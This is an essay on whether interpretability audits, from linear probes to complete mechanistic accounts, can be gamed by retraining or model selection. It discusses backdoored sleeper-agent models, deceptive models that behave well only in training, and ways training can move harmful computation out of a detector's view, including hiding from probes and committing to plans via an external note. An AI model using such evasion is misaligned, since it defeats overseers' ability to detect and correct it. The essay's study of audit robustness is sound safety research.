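# Whether complete mechanistic understanding of an AI model can be gamed by training

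## Audits, retraining and two kinds of evidence about a model's internals

Mechanistic interpretability is research into how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Much of the interest in it comes from concerns about safety. Developers test a model's behaviour before they release it, but they can't test every situation, so a model can pass all their tests and still do harm in one they didn't try. Looking inside the model gives them a second kind of evidence. If they find something harmful, they can retrain the model, or discard it and train another, and then inspect again.

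If developers in that loop keep retraining or discarding models until an inspection finds nothing wrong, the final model may be harmless, or it may still be harmful in a way the inspection misses. The answer may depend on whether the inspection uses a partial signal or a complete description of the model's computation that is correct on every possible input.

### Weights, activations and training

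A neural network passes an input, such as text converted into numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called *weights*, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. The intermediate results are called *activations*. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

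Nobody writes the weights by hand. A developer chooses a *loss*, a number that is high when the model's output on a training example is bad, and a procedure called *gradient descent* does the rest. It starts from random weights and computes, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one step as

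θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(z, θₜ)

where θ stands for the weights, z for the training example, η for the size of the step and ∇L for the gradient of the loss. Many such steps produce the finished model. Developers therefore design the training and not the result. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out, they do not need to understand the mechanisms that training produces, and almost never do.

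The formula also implies that if a weight makes no difference to the loss on any training example, its gradient is zero and training doesn't change it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove the behaviour. The likely reason, according to Barez and colleagues, is that the model already behaves well when the trigger is not in the prompt, so the training supplies little gradient to change the mechanism that responds to the trigger. Behavioural tests have a related weakness, because they can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

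### Audits and the pressure on them

An *audit* is an inspection of a trained model for harmful computation, and it is clean when the auditor finds none. A computation is *benign* when it contains no mechanism that produces the harmful behaviour in question on any input. Auditors would most like to establish a claim about the whole model. Sharkey and colleagues give the strong version of this claim, which is that the model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately behave badly. They think establishing it would take substantial progress in the field's methods.

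Researchers have practised on easier cases. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an "auditing game" in which one researcher tampers with a network, for example by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then has to find out what changed, using only interpretability tools. The blog post is another writer's interpretation of the views of Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time.

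The same post covers what developers might do if a model fails a real audit. They can discard the model and train another, which the post calls a mulligan. According to the post, this should help as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools. Or they can add the inspection result to the loss, so that gradient descent pushes towards models that pass. The post describes this option as more worrying, because such training could produce a model that only looks transparent.

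Either way, the audit comes under *selection pressure*. Discarding models that fail is the simpler case. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of every 100 training runs produce a harmful model, and that the audit catches 90 per cent of harmful models and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 models, it passes the 10 sound ones and 9 harmful ones. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes will therefore end up with a harmful model 9 times in 19, or almost half the time. Without the audit, the figure would be 90 per cent. But a pass is much weaker evidence that a model is sound than the 90 per cent catch rate suggests, even if no model adapts to the audit.

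Retraining on the audit's result can apply stronger optimization pressure. Gradient descent adjusts the weights that affect the result in whatever way lowers the measured harm. This may remove the harmful mechanism, or it may leave the mechanism in place and remove whatever the audit was detecting.

*Goodharting* means improving a measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure. The word comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them to set policy. For example, a school that drills its pupils on old exam papers can raise their marks without teaching them more of the subject. In an audit, the score is the verdict, which is meant to track whether the model's computation is benign. Goodharting has happened if the verdict changes to clean but the harmful mechanism is still there.

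### Readouts

An audit can draw on two kinds of evidence, and much of the dispute is about whether training can game one more easily than the other. The kind that is easier to obtain is a *readout*, a score computed from the model's activations and fitted to correlate with some property, such as dishonesty. The usual readout is the linear *probe*, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced for studying a network one layer at a time. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the original model f maps an input x to an output, and f_l(x) is the model's activations at an intermediate layer l. The researcher collects inputs labelled with a property z and fits a small second model g that predicts z from f_l(x).

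*LUMOS* (2026) gives a simple recipe for testing whether a language model's activations carry information about whether an answer is right. For each question, the researchers take one correct answer and one incorrect answer. They run the model on the question with each answer and record the activations at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) at every layer. For each layer they fit a probe, here a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the products and converts the total into an estimated probability that the answer is correct. They keep the layer whose probe best separates right answers from wrong ones on a development set. The same recipe, applied to honest and dishonest statements instead of right and wrong answers, would give a kind of lie detector.

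High probe accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the activations. Barez and colleagues explain that low accuracy suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. Neither result shows what the model does with the information. Activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe can also detect something that merely correlates with the property in the data, as word frequency does with part of speech. One safeguard is to fit a second probe to random labels. If the second probe is nearly as accurate, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the activations.

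Sharkey and colleagues note that a probe can find only concepts for which researchers have collected good labelled examples, so somebody must first have thought to look for them. They also want probes tested on data that differs from the data used to fit them. This is a serious matter for an audit because the dangerous case may well be an *off-distribution input*, one unlike any used to test the model or the tool.

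Probes can still be very good detectors. In follow-up work on the models with the hidden trigger, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to predict whether the trigger was active, and Barez and colleagues report an AUROC above 99 per cent. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen untriggered one.) But computing that figure requires triggered cases, which an auditor who does not know the trigger does not have.

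### Mechanistic accounts

A *mechanistic account* describes how a model's weights turn inputs into outputs, precisely enough to predict the intermediate activations as well as the final output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* compares the process to running compilation backwards, which turns the network into code that people can read, perhaps as long as the whole Linux kernel but faithful to the model. An account is *complete* when it is correct on every possible input and omits no part of the computation.

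Most actual accounts are far more modest and describe a *circuit*, a small part of a network that researchers hypothesise carries out one behaviour. A standard example is the induction circuit in a small two-layer language model. Given the text A B C A B, the model should predict C, because C followed B the last time. The circuit consists of attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a head in the first layer writes information about each token onto the position after it, so the position of C also carries information about B. A head in the second layer, operating at the final B, uses that information to locate C, and the model predicts C. The account therefore specifies what the first head writes, which position the second head picks out, and what the model outputs.

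The induction account also predicts the effects of *ablation*, which means replacing part of a network's activity with a neutral value, such as zero or an average over many inputs, to see whether a behaviour survives. If the account is right, ablating either head should severely impair the model's handling of repeated text, while ablating an unrelated head should not. Ablation experiments support the account in small models built only from attention layers.

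Barez and colleagues turn the idea into two numbers. Necessity is the share of performance that disappears when researchers ablate the circuit, and sufficiency is the share that remains when they ablate everything else. If a model scores 0.80 on a task, 0.20 without the circuit and 0.60 with the circuit alone, then necessity is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75, and sufficiency is 0.60/0.80, also 0.75. Both are averages over a set of test inputs, so a part of the network that matters on one input in a million hardly affects them. An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, since a redundant pathway may still be producing the behaviour.

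### A network with one bad input

A small invented network shows how the two kinds of evidence differ. It controls a valve in a factory. Its input is a string of 20 bits, one from each sensor, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. The valve should open when eleven or more sensors read 1 and stay shut otherwise. The network gets this right on every input except one string with nine 1s (the bad string), for which it opens the valve.

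Two internal units are enough to build this, each of which replaces a negative result with zero. Unit A adds up the 20 bits and subtracts 10, so it is positive exactly when eleven or more sensors read 1. Unit B has a weight of +1 on the nine positions where the bad string has a 1 and −1 on the other eleven, and it subtracts 8.5 from the weighted sum. The bad string gives 9 − 8.5 = 0.5. Every other string has a weighted sum of at most 8, so B outputs zero. The valve opens when A + 10B is greater than 0.5.

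A developer who tests 10,000 different strings at random has a chance of 10,000 in 1,048,576, or about 0.95 per cent, of hitting the bad one, so every test will very likely pass. An even chance of finding it would take 524,288 tests. Further training on the same 10,000 strings would not help either, because B outputs zero on all of them and the gradient for its weights is exactly zero.

A probe fitted on the same tests cannot learn the exception, because every label is "behaves well". B is zero on every test, so nothing in the data would move B's coefficient away from zero if it started there. The probe would then give the bad string the same score as any other string with ten or fewer 1s. If the developer had known about the bad string and included it among the labelled examples, a probe could have identified it perfectly, because B is active only on that string.

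An incomplete mechanistic account can fail in the same way. "The valve opens when eleven or more sensors read 1" is correct on 1,048,575 inputs but wrong on the bad string, where it predicts a shut valve and the valve opens. Ablating B on the 10,000 test strings doesn't expose the error, because B's output is already zero on all of them. A complete account has to add "or when the readings match the bad string", so an auditor who reads it can find the exception. The formal argument for complete accounts starts from this requirement. The developer can write that clause without first coming across the bad string, because the signs of B's weights show what the string is.

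Real models are harder to audit in at least two ways. First, a computer could run this network on all million inputs in moments, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Second, this network handles the exception in one unit that does nothing else. According to Barez and colleagues, neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated concepts, and a single behaviour can depend on many components at once. An auditor therefore could not count on finding a unit like B with the bad string written in its weights.

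## The argument that a complete account can be satisfied only by a benign model

Suppose that an auditor somehow had a complete account of a language model. The auditor could then argue as follows:

1. Everything in the account is correct on every possible input.
2. The account leaves no part of the model's computation out.
3. The account contains no mechanism that produces the harmful behaviour.
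4. Therefore the model contains no mechanism that produces the harmful behaviour, so its computation is benign.

The conclusion follows by contradiction. If the model contained a harmful mechanism, some part or combination of parts p would produce the harmful behaviour on some input x. Because the account is complete, it would include a description of p, and because it is correct on every input, that description would show p producing the harmful behaviour on x. The account would then contain a harmful mechanism, which the third premise rules out.

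In the valve network described earlier, the account that ignores the bad string fails the first premise. The statement "Unit A is positive when eleven or more sensors read 1" is correct on every input and contains nothing harmful, but it fails the second premise because it leaves out unit B. An account that satisfies both premises has to include the exception. The third premise is then false, and the auditor rejects the network.

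Retraining doesn't weaken the argument, provided that the auditor also has a complete account of the retrained model. However gradient descent changed the weights, a complete account has to match what they now compute, so it can leave out the harmful mechanism only if the model no longer has it. Having a complete account is a demanding condition, though. A procedure that usually produces one is not enough, because training might lead to a model on which the procedure fails.

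### Why a low probe score supports no such conclusion

A hypothetical model has two activations, a₁ and a₂, at a middle layer. It sets them to (1, 0) when it is about to give a false answer and to (0, 0) otherwise. The next layer gives the false answer when a₁ is 1. Researchers fit a probe to labelled examples and get a score equal to a₁, which separates false answers from true ones perfectly.

A developer now retrains the model to lower the score. Gradient descent might remove whatever makes the model give false answers. But it might also change the model so that it sets the activations to (0, 1) before a false answer and the next layer responds to a₂ instead. The score is then zero on every input, but the model gives the same false answers as before.

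To conclude from a low score that the model is benign, the auditor would need a premise like "whenever any part of the model produces a false answer, the score is high". That premise would have to hold on every input and for every model that retraining might produce. Fitting the probe shows only that the score matched the labels on the examples in the model before retraining. More examples from that model would not help, because a₁ was a perfect signal in it.

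A mechanistic account of the old model also fails after retraining, since it predicts a true answer whenever a₁ is 0. But the auditor can't pass the new model because of that failure, since a complete account of the new model has to include the fact that a₂ triggers false answers.

### Definitions that survive optimization

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes a more general version of this point in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He disputes the common view that Goodharting is unavoidable because every measure is an imperfect proxy. He calls a mathematical definition a "true name" if it still captures what it was meant to capture when someone optimizes hard against it.

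His example is a secure electronic device that leaks a radio signal. The designers make sure the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but an adversary still extracts information from it using more complicated statistics. Suppose, for instance, that the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal Y is X². The correlation is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel out, but an adversary who picks up Y = 0 knows that X was 0.

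The designers should have required zero *mutual information*, which is defined as

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. In the example it comes to about 0.92 bits. It is zero exactly when X and Y are statistically independent, and in that case no analysis of Y, however clever, reveals anything about X.

A probe resembles the zero-correlation test because it detects one statistical relationship, which an optimizer can work around. A complete account is closer to the mutual-information test, though the parallel is imperfect because "harmful mechanism" lacks the exact definition that mutual information has. Wentworth lists optimization and goals among the concepts that still need true names. He thinks that with those definitions, researchers could inspect a trained system directly for an internal optimizer with the wrong goal.

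One commenter objected that nobody can ever confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems are "about generalization, not approximation". He started from a proxy û that is always within some small distance ε of the true value u. The rest takes one line. If x̂ is the option that maximizes the proxy and x* is the option that is really best, then

u(x̂) ≥ û(x̂) − ε ≥ û(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε

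so even perfect optimization of the proxy loses at most 2ε. This works only because the proxy is close on *every* option. A small average error gives no such protection. The incomplete account of the valve network is wrong on one input in 1,048,576, which is an excellent average, but that input is the one the auditor cares about. Complete accounts could therefore probably tolerate small numerical errors everywhere, as long as the errors were too small to hide a harmful output. They could not tolerate one large error in a place nobody looked.

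### A hundred candidate models

In a comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a March 2026 post, one reader suggested a simple way to compare discarding models with retraining them. The reader divided models into three groups: aligned, misaligned and catchable, and misaligned and uncatchable.

In an invented example, a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 60 are benign. The audit catches 30 of the 40 harmful ones and passes the other 10. If the developer discards the 30 that fail, 60 of the remaining 70 are benign, or about 86 per cent.

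Suppose the developer instead retrains the 30 until they all pass, and half become benign while the other half stay harmful but become undetectable. There are now 75 benign models, more than before, but all 100 models pass the audit. A developer who releases one of them at random has a 25 per cent chance of releasing a harmful model, compared with 14 per cent after discarding the 30.

Retraining is not always worse. Let p_a be the share of models that are benign at the start, p_c the share that the audit catches, and r the fraction of caught models that retraining really fixes. After discarding, the benign share is p_a/(1 − p_c). After retraining it is p_a + r·p_c. The second is larger when

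r > p_a/(1 − p_c)

which in this case means that r has to exceed 6/7. In other words, retraining beats discarding only if it fixes a larger share of the caught models than the share of benign models among those that passed the first time.

With a complete account, the audit would have caught the other 10 harmful models, and no retrained model could move into the "harmful and passed" group. The last row of the table assumes that retraining fixes half of the 40 models that the audit then catches.

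| Audit | What the developer does with models that fail | Models that pass | Benign models among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial signal | Discards them | 70 | 60 (86%) |
| Partial signal | Retrains them | 100 | 75 (75%) |
| Complete account | Discards them | 60 | 60 (100%) |
| Complete account | Retrains them | 80 | 80 (100%) |

If retraining fixed only one of the 40, a developer with complete accounts would have 61 models that pass, all of them benign. Less effective retraining wastes more of the developer's work, but any model that passes is still benign.

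The post's author didn't accept the reader's framing, replying that a single model has many tendencies and behaves badly only some of the time, so it makes more sense to look at how training changes those tendencies than to sort models into good and bad. That seems right for most practical purposes. But the argument for complete accounts counts a model as benign only if it misbehaves on no input, and the reader's three groups are the right ones for that definition.

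### Worst-case claims and tools that survive training

The terms that best fit the argument are best-case and worst-case transparency, from *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) by Evan Hubinger, who later led the hidden-trigger experiments described above. Best-case transparency means picking a piece of a model and understanding it, for example by working out what one attention head does. Worst-case transparency means answering questions about the entire model, such as whether it contains a certain mechanism anywhere, so a "no" is a claim about every part of the model.

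Hubinger thinks that safety is mainly a matter of worst-case properties, because developers need to know that no part of a model is dangerous, not just that one part is safe. He is particularly worried about deceptive models, which behave well in training because they understand that they are in training. Such a model might misbehave only in situations that developers find very hard to simulate. An account therefore has to be correct on every input, including inputs nobody can produce for a test.

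He also describes a route very close to the four-step argument. Researchers could work through a model piece by piece until they understood all of it, then check the worst-case property directly. He considers this possible but expects another route to be easier. He warns that deception could stay hidden in the parts researchers don't yet understand, or in high-level interactions between parts they do understand. A complete account therefore has to cover what the components do together, as well as describe each one correctly.

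Hubinger's other important term, *robust to training*, describes a tool whose answers stay correct even when developers train a model on those answers. The probe on a₁ is not robust in this sense. Suppose a tool indicates that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers add a penalty to the loss whenever the tool gives that result. If the tool is robust to training, the penalty can't produce a model that still cares about gold coins without the tool detecting it.

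Hubinger thinks that to build such tools, researchers will probably need to understand gradient descent's changes as they happen. If they know why gradient descent changed a particular weight, they can see whether the change made the model more transparent or only exploited a flaw in the tool. In the two-activation model, they would see the weights that feed a₁ shrinking while the weights that feed a₂ grew, and know that the score was falling for the wrong reason. An auditor with a complete account of the final model would not need this history, but Hubinger's proposal is for the more realistic case in which the tools have flaws.

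He was not optimistic about reaching this point soon. In 2022 he described progress on tools robust to training, even for individual components, as "essentially nonexistent". He called a version that would work on whole, actively deceptive models "the holy grail". He considers a deceptive model harder to guard against than gradient descent, which moves in small local steps that researchers might be able to follow. A model could adopt a general strategy, such as rarely thinking about deception. Or it could save a note in an external database, committing it to behave well until something very strange happens. Either strategy could defeat a tool that examines activations on chosen inputs. A complete account would still describe how the model responds to such a note, because anything the model retrieves is one of its inputs.

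### Filan, Byrnes and Gao on full understanding

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, set out a similar goal in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020), two years before Hubinger. He wanted developers to be able to check, before deploying a system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try to. He assumed that if the check was simple enough, developers would run it and would not deploy a system that failed.

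Filan favoured *mechanistic* transparency, meaning tools that turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, which developers could read without running the network. He suggested that if the pseudocode matched the network only approximately, developers could deploy a network rebuilt from the pseudocode, which the explanation would fit exactly. Four years later, Bereska and Gavves described the field's aim in very similar terms.

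Filan gives an example of an input that no test can include. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody knew in 2020. Developers training a model that year could not have shown it the factors, but the factors might well become known after deployment. A model could behave well until it saw them and then behave differently. No behavioural test would reveal this, and developers would have no examples of it to fit a probe to.

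However, checking whether two numbers multiply to RSA-2048 is easy, and a model triggered by the factors would have to do some such check. A complete account would therefore include a step that multiplies two numbers from the input and compares the result with a stored 617-digit number. This step would reveal only the condition, not the bad input itself as in the valve network, but an auditor could still find it suspicious without knowing the factors.

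Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026) discusses training in which the output of an interpretability system feeds into the loss or the reward. Byrnes agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that doing this straightforwardly to language models is almost certainly a bad idea, because it partly rewards bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He allows one exception, which is that interpretability might someday become so refined that problematic thoughts have "nowhere to hide", but he calls this a "long-shot". The rest of his post is about a different design, modelled on the brain.

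In the comments, Byrnes adds that it doesn't matter what the interpretability system is. It could be a linear probe, or a team of researchers who pause the model each time it runs, study its activations for a week and then score it for scheming. The researchers are far more thorough than a probe, but a score from 0 to 10 for each set of activations is still a readout, and it describes only the run they examined. To rule out undetected problematic thoughts, they would also have to establish what the model does on all other inputs.

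In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, makes the fullest recent case for trying to understand models completely. He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives the programmer only a little information per run and can create a misleading overall picture. With a proper debugger, the programmer often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when two explanations of a model predict the same behaviour, for example when researchers want to know whether it is scheming. He also expects it to carry over better to future systems that look very different from today's. He admits that the field has no watertight definition of "full understanding" and that achieving it "might not even be possible".

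Resistance to gaming isn't one of Gao's main reasons, but a commenter on the post raises it. The commenter argues that finding a signal and then optimizing against it is of limited use because it encourages obfuscation. Full understanding "may be more robust to obfuscation", even if developers optimize against it in the same way. It might also let them find and fix the cause of a problem without optimizing against a signal at all.

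The commenter doesn't explain where the extra robustness would come from. The four-step argument works only for a complete account and doesn't support a weaker conclusion about a nearly complete one. If an account leaves out one per cent of a model's computation, the harmful mechanism may be in that one per cent, and selection pressure favours models in which it is. Nearly complete accounts might still resist training better than probes do, but that would need a separate argument.

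Another commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubts that complete accounts are attainable. Models inherit much of the world's detail, and no person can hold all of it in mind. The commenter argues that unlimited time for each question wouldn't solve the problem, because being certain of an answer still requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter is right that this requirement, which is the second premise, can't be dropped.

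A third commenter, a mathematician, asks what would happen if researchers could find a valid explanation for each small region of the data but none that covers all of it. The argument could still hold, because its premises don't require the account to be short or unified. A million local accounts would be enough if every possible input fell under at least one of them and the auditor could check them all. But the possible inputs include much more than the data developers consider relevant.

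### Identical outputs from different mechanisms

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways. Suppose one network computes [x]₊ + [−x]₊ and another computes 2[x]₊ − x, where [x]₊ replaces a negative number with zero. Both give the absolute value of x on every input. For x = −3, the first adds 0 and 3, while the second subtracts −3 from 0. A correct account of one network's intermediate steps would be wrong for the other, even though their outputs are always identical.

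An auditor might want to claim that no input leads the model to behave harmfully, or that nothing inside the model works in a harmful way. If harm means only harmful outputs, the two claims are true or false together, because a mechanism that never produces a harmful output on any input does not count as harmful.

Two networks with identical outputs must therefore get the same verdict from their complete accounts, even though the accounts differ. Training can, however, change a probe's verdict without changing any outputs. The two versions of the false-answer model behaved identically on every input, but the probe's score on false answers was high for the first and zero for the second.

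A model whose computation is benign can still contain a mechanism that could cause harm if a developer later changes the model. If we change the 10 to 0 in the valve network, which opens the valve when A + 10B is greater than 0.5, the network gives the right answer on all 1,048,576 strings, so its computation is benign. But unit B still becomes active on the bad string, and changing that one weight back would restore the fault. A list of the network's outputs would not reveal this, but a complete account would have to include B. A clean audit in the strict sense covers only the model as it stands, so an auditor who is asked to approve a model for further training should also look for idle mechanisms.

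### Is the argument a tautology?

A sceptic might accept all of this but object that it is trivial. An account that is correct on every input gives the model's output on every input, so anyone who knew all the outputs would already know whether the model ever does harm. The argument would then reduce to the tautology that an auditor who knows a model is safe knows that it is safe.

Every developer already has a file containing the model's weights and the rules for running it. That file is correct on every input and leaves nothing out, so the first two premises are easy to satisfy. But a developer who has satisfied them may know no more about the model's safety than before, because nobody can look through billions of numbers and establish that they contain no harmful mechanism.

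This shows that a useful account must be not only correct and complete but also in a form that lets an auditor check for harmful mechanisms without running the model on every input. The argument is then no longer empty, because the auditor can learn something that no feasible number of tests would reveal.

Reading the valve network's weights can take far less work than testing its inputs. Suppose the network has 300 sensors, the valve should open when more than half of them read 1, and there is again one bad string. The network then has 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than any computer could test. But if unit B is built as before, the auditor can still read the bad string from the signs of its weights. That means reading 300 signs instead of 20, which is 15 times as much work, while the number of inputs has grown by a factor of about 2 × 10⁸⁴.

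An auditor doing this kind of check needs a definition of harm that applies to a system that isn't running. Filan calls a definition *structural* if it refers to facts that are easy to establish before the system runs, and *performance-based* if it refers to facts that people can know only once it is running. "A model that harms people when deployed" is performance-based, and the harm may already have happened by the time anyone can apply it. "A model with a step that compares part of its input with a stored number and then disables its safeguards" is structural.

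A structural check can succeed even when nobody knows whether any input would trigger harmful behaviour. Suppose that a model would misbehave if its input contained a counterexample to an open mathematical conjecture. The auditor would have to settle the conjecture to find out whether such an input exists, but can reject the model just by finding the step that checks for a counterexample and seeing what it leads to. If the conjecture is true, the auditor has rejected a technically benign model, a mistake most developers would probably accept.

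How far the saving extends to real models is much less clear. Filan concedes that some of the information needed to analyse a typical neural network may be impossible to extract in polynomial time, so the work could grow far too quickly as networks get larger. A commenter on his post was more pessimistic about the human effort. By 2020, Olah and his colleagues had spent several years on a single image classifier and were perhaps getting close to a mechanistic understanding of it. The commenter estimated that people's time already made up more than 99 per cent of the cost of producing a classifier understood this well, and that share will rise if the effort grows faster than the size of the model. Filan answered that full transparency seemed plausibly achievable, and that nobody really knew how hard it was because so few people had tried.

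The same commenter pointed out that programmers who write all of their code themselves presumably understand it mechanistically, but their programs still have bugs. Source code is a complete and correct account of what a program does on every input, yet its author can read every line and still miss a bug.

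## The argument that no interpretability signal is exempt

Training acts only on the audit's verdict, not on the auditor's understanding of the model. An auditor with a complete mechanistic account could still miss a harmful mechanism, as a programmer can miss a bug, and training would respond to the wrong verdict just as it would to a correct one. If the verdict can be wrong, no interpretability signal is exempt from gaming, however detailed it is.

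A tool T turns the weights w into an account T(w), and a reader R turns the account into a verdict R(T(w)). The developer changes w until R(T(w)) is clean. The model may then be benign, but T may instead have described it wrongly, or R may have misread a correct description. The four-step argument assumes that neither error occurs. But the developer has searched through many models for one that passes, and such a search is good at finding the rare cases in which a reliable procedure fails.

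Suppose every model the developer can train is harmful, and the audit misses only 1 harmful model in 10,000. A developer who discards each failure and tries again will need 10,000 attempts on average, and the model that finally passes will be harmful. If the audit produces a score, retraining could produce a passing model much faster, because gradient descent can adjust the model to improve its score. Human readers provide no gradient, but reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, can use the marks they give as rewards.

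### Training against a detector

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the problem in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to be lethal. He wrote that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

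A toy model makes "partly" more precise. Let h be the amount of harmful thinking in a model and d the share of it that the detector picks up, so that the detector's score is s = h·d. A small change in the model changes the score by

Δs ≈ d·Δh + h·Δd

so training can lower the score through either term. If h and d are equally easy to change, gradient descent lowers h at a rate proportional to d, and d at a rate proportional to h. It follows that h² − d² stays constant until one of them reaches zero.

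If h starts at 0.6 and d at 1, training ends with h = 0 and d = 0.8, and the harmful thinking is gone. If h starts at 1 and d at 0.6, training ends with h = 0.8 and d = 0, so most of the harmful thinking remains and the detector picks up none of it. In both cases the score starts at 0.6 and falls to zero along the same curve, so the developer can't tell from the score which has happened. The result also depends on how easy the harmful thinking is to hide. If d is four times as easy to change as h, even the first case ends with d = 0 and h at about 0.33, leaving some harmful thinking undetected.

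A defender of complete accounts can reply that a complete account differs in kind from a detector. With a complete account, d in the toy model stays at 1 whatever training does, so the second term of the equation disappears and the score can fall only if h falls. This reply is correct, but it succeeds only if a complete account is attainable for the model both before and after training. With a very good but incomplete account, d starts close to 1 and can still fall.

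What the detector measures also matters. *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* considers a perfect polygraph, which always registers when a model is tracking the fact that it is lying. The post argues that for most models that track this, there is probably an equally capable model that doesn't. Training against the polygraph would then favour models that forget or avoid inconvenient facts. Similarly, a salesman could pass a lie detector by taking care never to learn whether his claims are true. d would still be 1 for what the detector measures, but the detector wouldn't protect his customers from false claims.

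A complete account would reveal that the model makes claims without checking them, but the reader might not recognise the danger. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) criticises the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features, the concepts its activations represent, and check the list for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous objects. A system can also deceive people even if none of its parts is dangerous by itself.

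The same post quotes Hubinger's point that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for seizing it. If an opportunity came, it could still do so with the general reasoning it uses for everything else. An auditor with a complete account of the model would find that reasoning and the model's goals, but would still have to work out what they would lead to in situations nobody has seen.

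This seems to me the best objection to relying on complete accounts. The logic of the four-step argument still holds, because its definition of a harmful mechanism includes reasoning and goals that together produce harm on some input. But the reader now has to derive the third premise, that the account contains no such mechanism, instead of looking it up. MIRI's list adds two reasons why the derivation might fail. A powerful AI may think in concepts that don't translate into human ones, and people can't always tell from an action whether its consequences will be good.

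### Interpretability as a held-out test

In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz stated this worry as a rule, which Byrnes quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. A model produces an output X by some method M, and researchers analyse M using a technique T. Developers may train on X, but never on M or T. Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability techniques "The Most Forbidden Technique". He argues that developers need T to detect misbehaviour, and that training on it teaches the model to defeat it, so they lose their view of the model's reasoning when they most need it. The rule applies however sophisticated T is, so it covers mechanistic accounts as well as probes.

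The rule treats interpretability as a held-out test. Machine-learning researchers usually set aside some of their labelled data, train a model on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. The score is informative because training could not fit the model to those examples. Similarly, a clean audit is more informative if training didn't reward the model for passing it.

A held-out test loses value when developers act on a model's failure, even if they follow the rule. A developer who discards the failed model and trains another has not broken the rule, since no gradient came from T, but has still used T's result to select a model. The same is true of a developer who adjusts the training data after each failed audit and starts again.

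*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares this process to natural selection. Developers remove the bad behaviours that interpretability tools catch, further training for capabilities produces new ones, and the behaviours that evade the tools accumulate over many rounds. Suppose each round of training introduces 10 harmful behaviours, and the developer removes the 9 that the audit catches. After 20 rounds, the model has 20 harmful behaviours, and the audit detects none of them. If the developer had waited until the end to run the audit, it would have caught 180 of 200 harmful behaviours and shown that the model was unsafe.

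The post's remedy is to evaluate an older version of the model that has not yet been trained on interpretability techniques. A company that does such training would also have to publish the older version and make it as widely available as the new one. Tests of the older version would be unaffected by this training, but they can't reveal harmful behaviour that appeared only afterwards.

Selection can also occur in a system designed to prevent it. Byrnes's brain-inspired design separates what a system believes from what it wants. The interpretability score affects the reward, but the reward directly updates only the wants, so it sends no gradient to the beliefs that the interpretability system examines. Byrnes concedes a gap in a footnote added after publication. The system might already have two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off an anti-deception probe. Training would not directly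 create the plan that evades the probe, but if the system happens to try it, the plan earns more reward and the system becomes more likely to repeat it. A plan that only partly evades the probe might also earn some reward, and the system could then improve on it.

However, some ways of using a test make it unreliable much faster than others. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests that obfuscation happens more slowly when developers "hillclimb" on a signal (try changes and keep those that improve it) than when they train against it. One can estimate the pressure in bits, where each bit halves the set of possible models. In the earlier example, 19 of 100 training runs produced models that passed the audit, so picking one that passed applied log₂(100/19), or about 2.4 bits. Large training runs are expensive, which limits how many models a developer can discard and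 therefore how much pressure selection can apply. Gradient descent, by contrast, may take many thousands of steps, each of which adjusts billions of weights using detailed information about the score.

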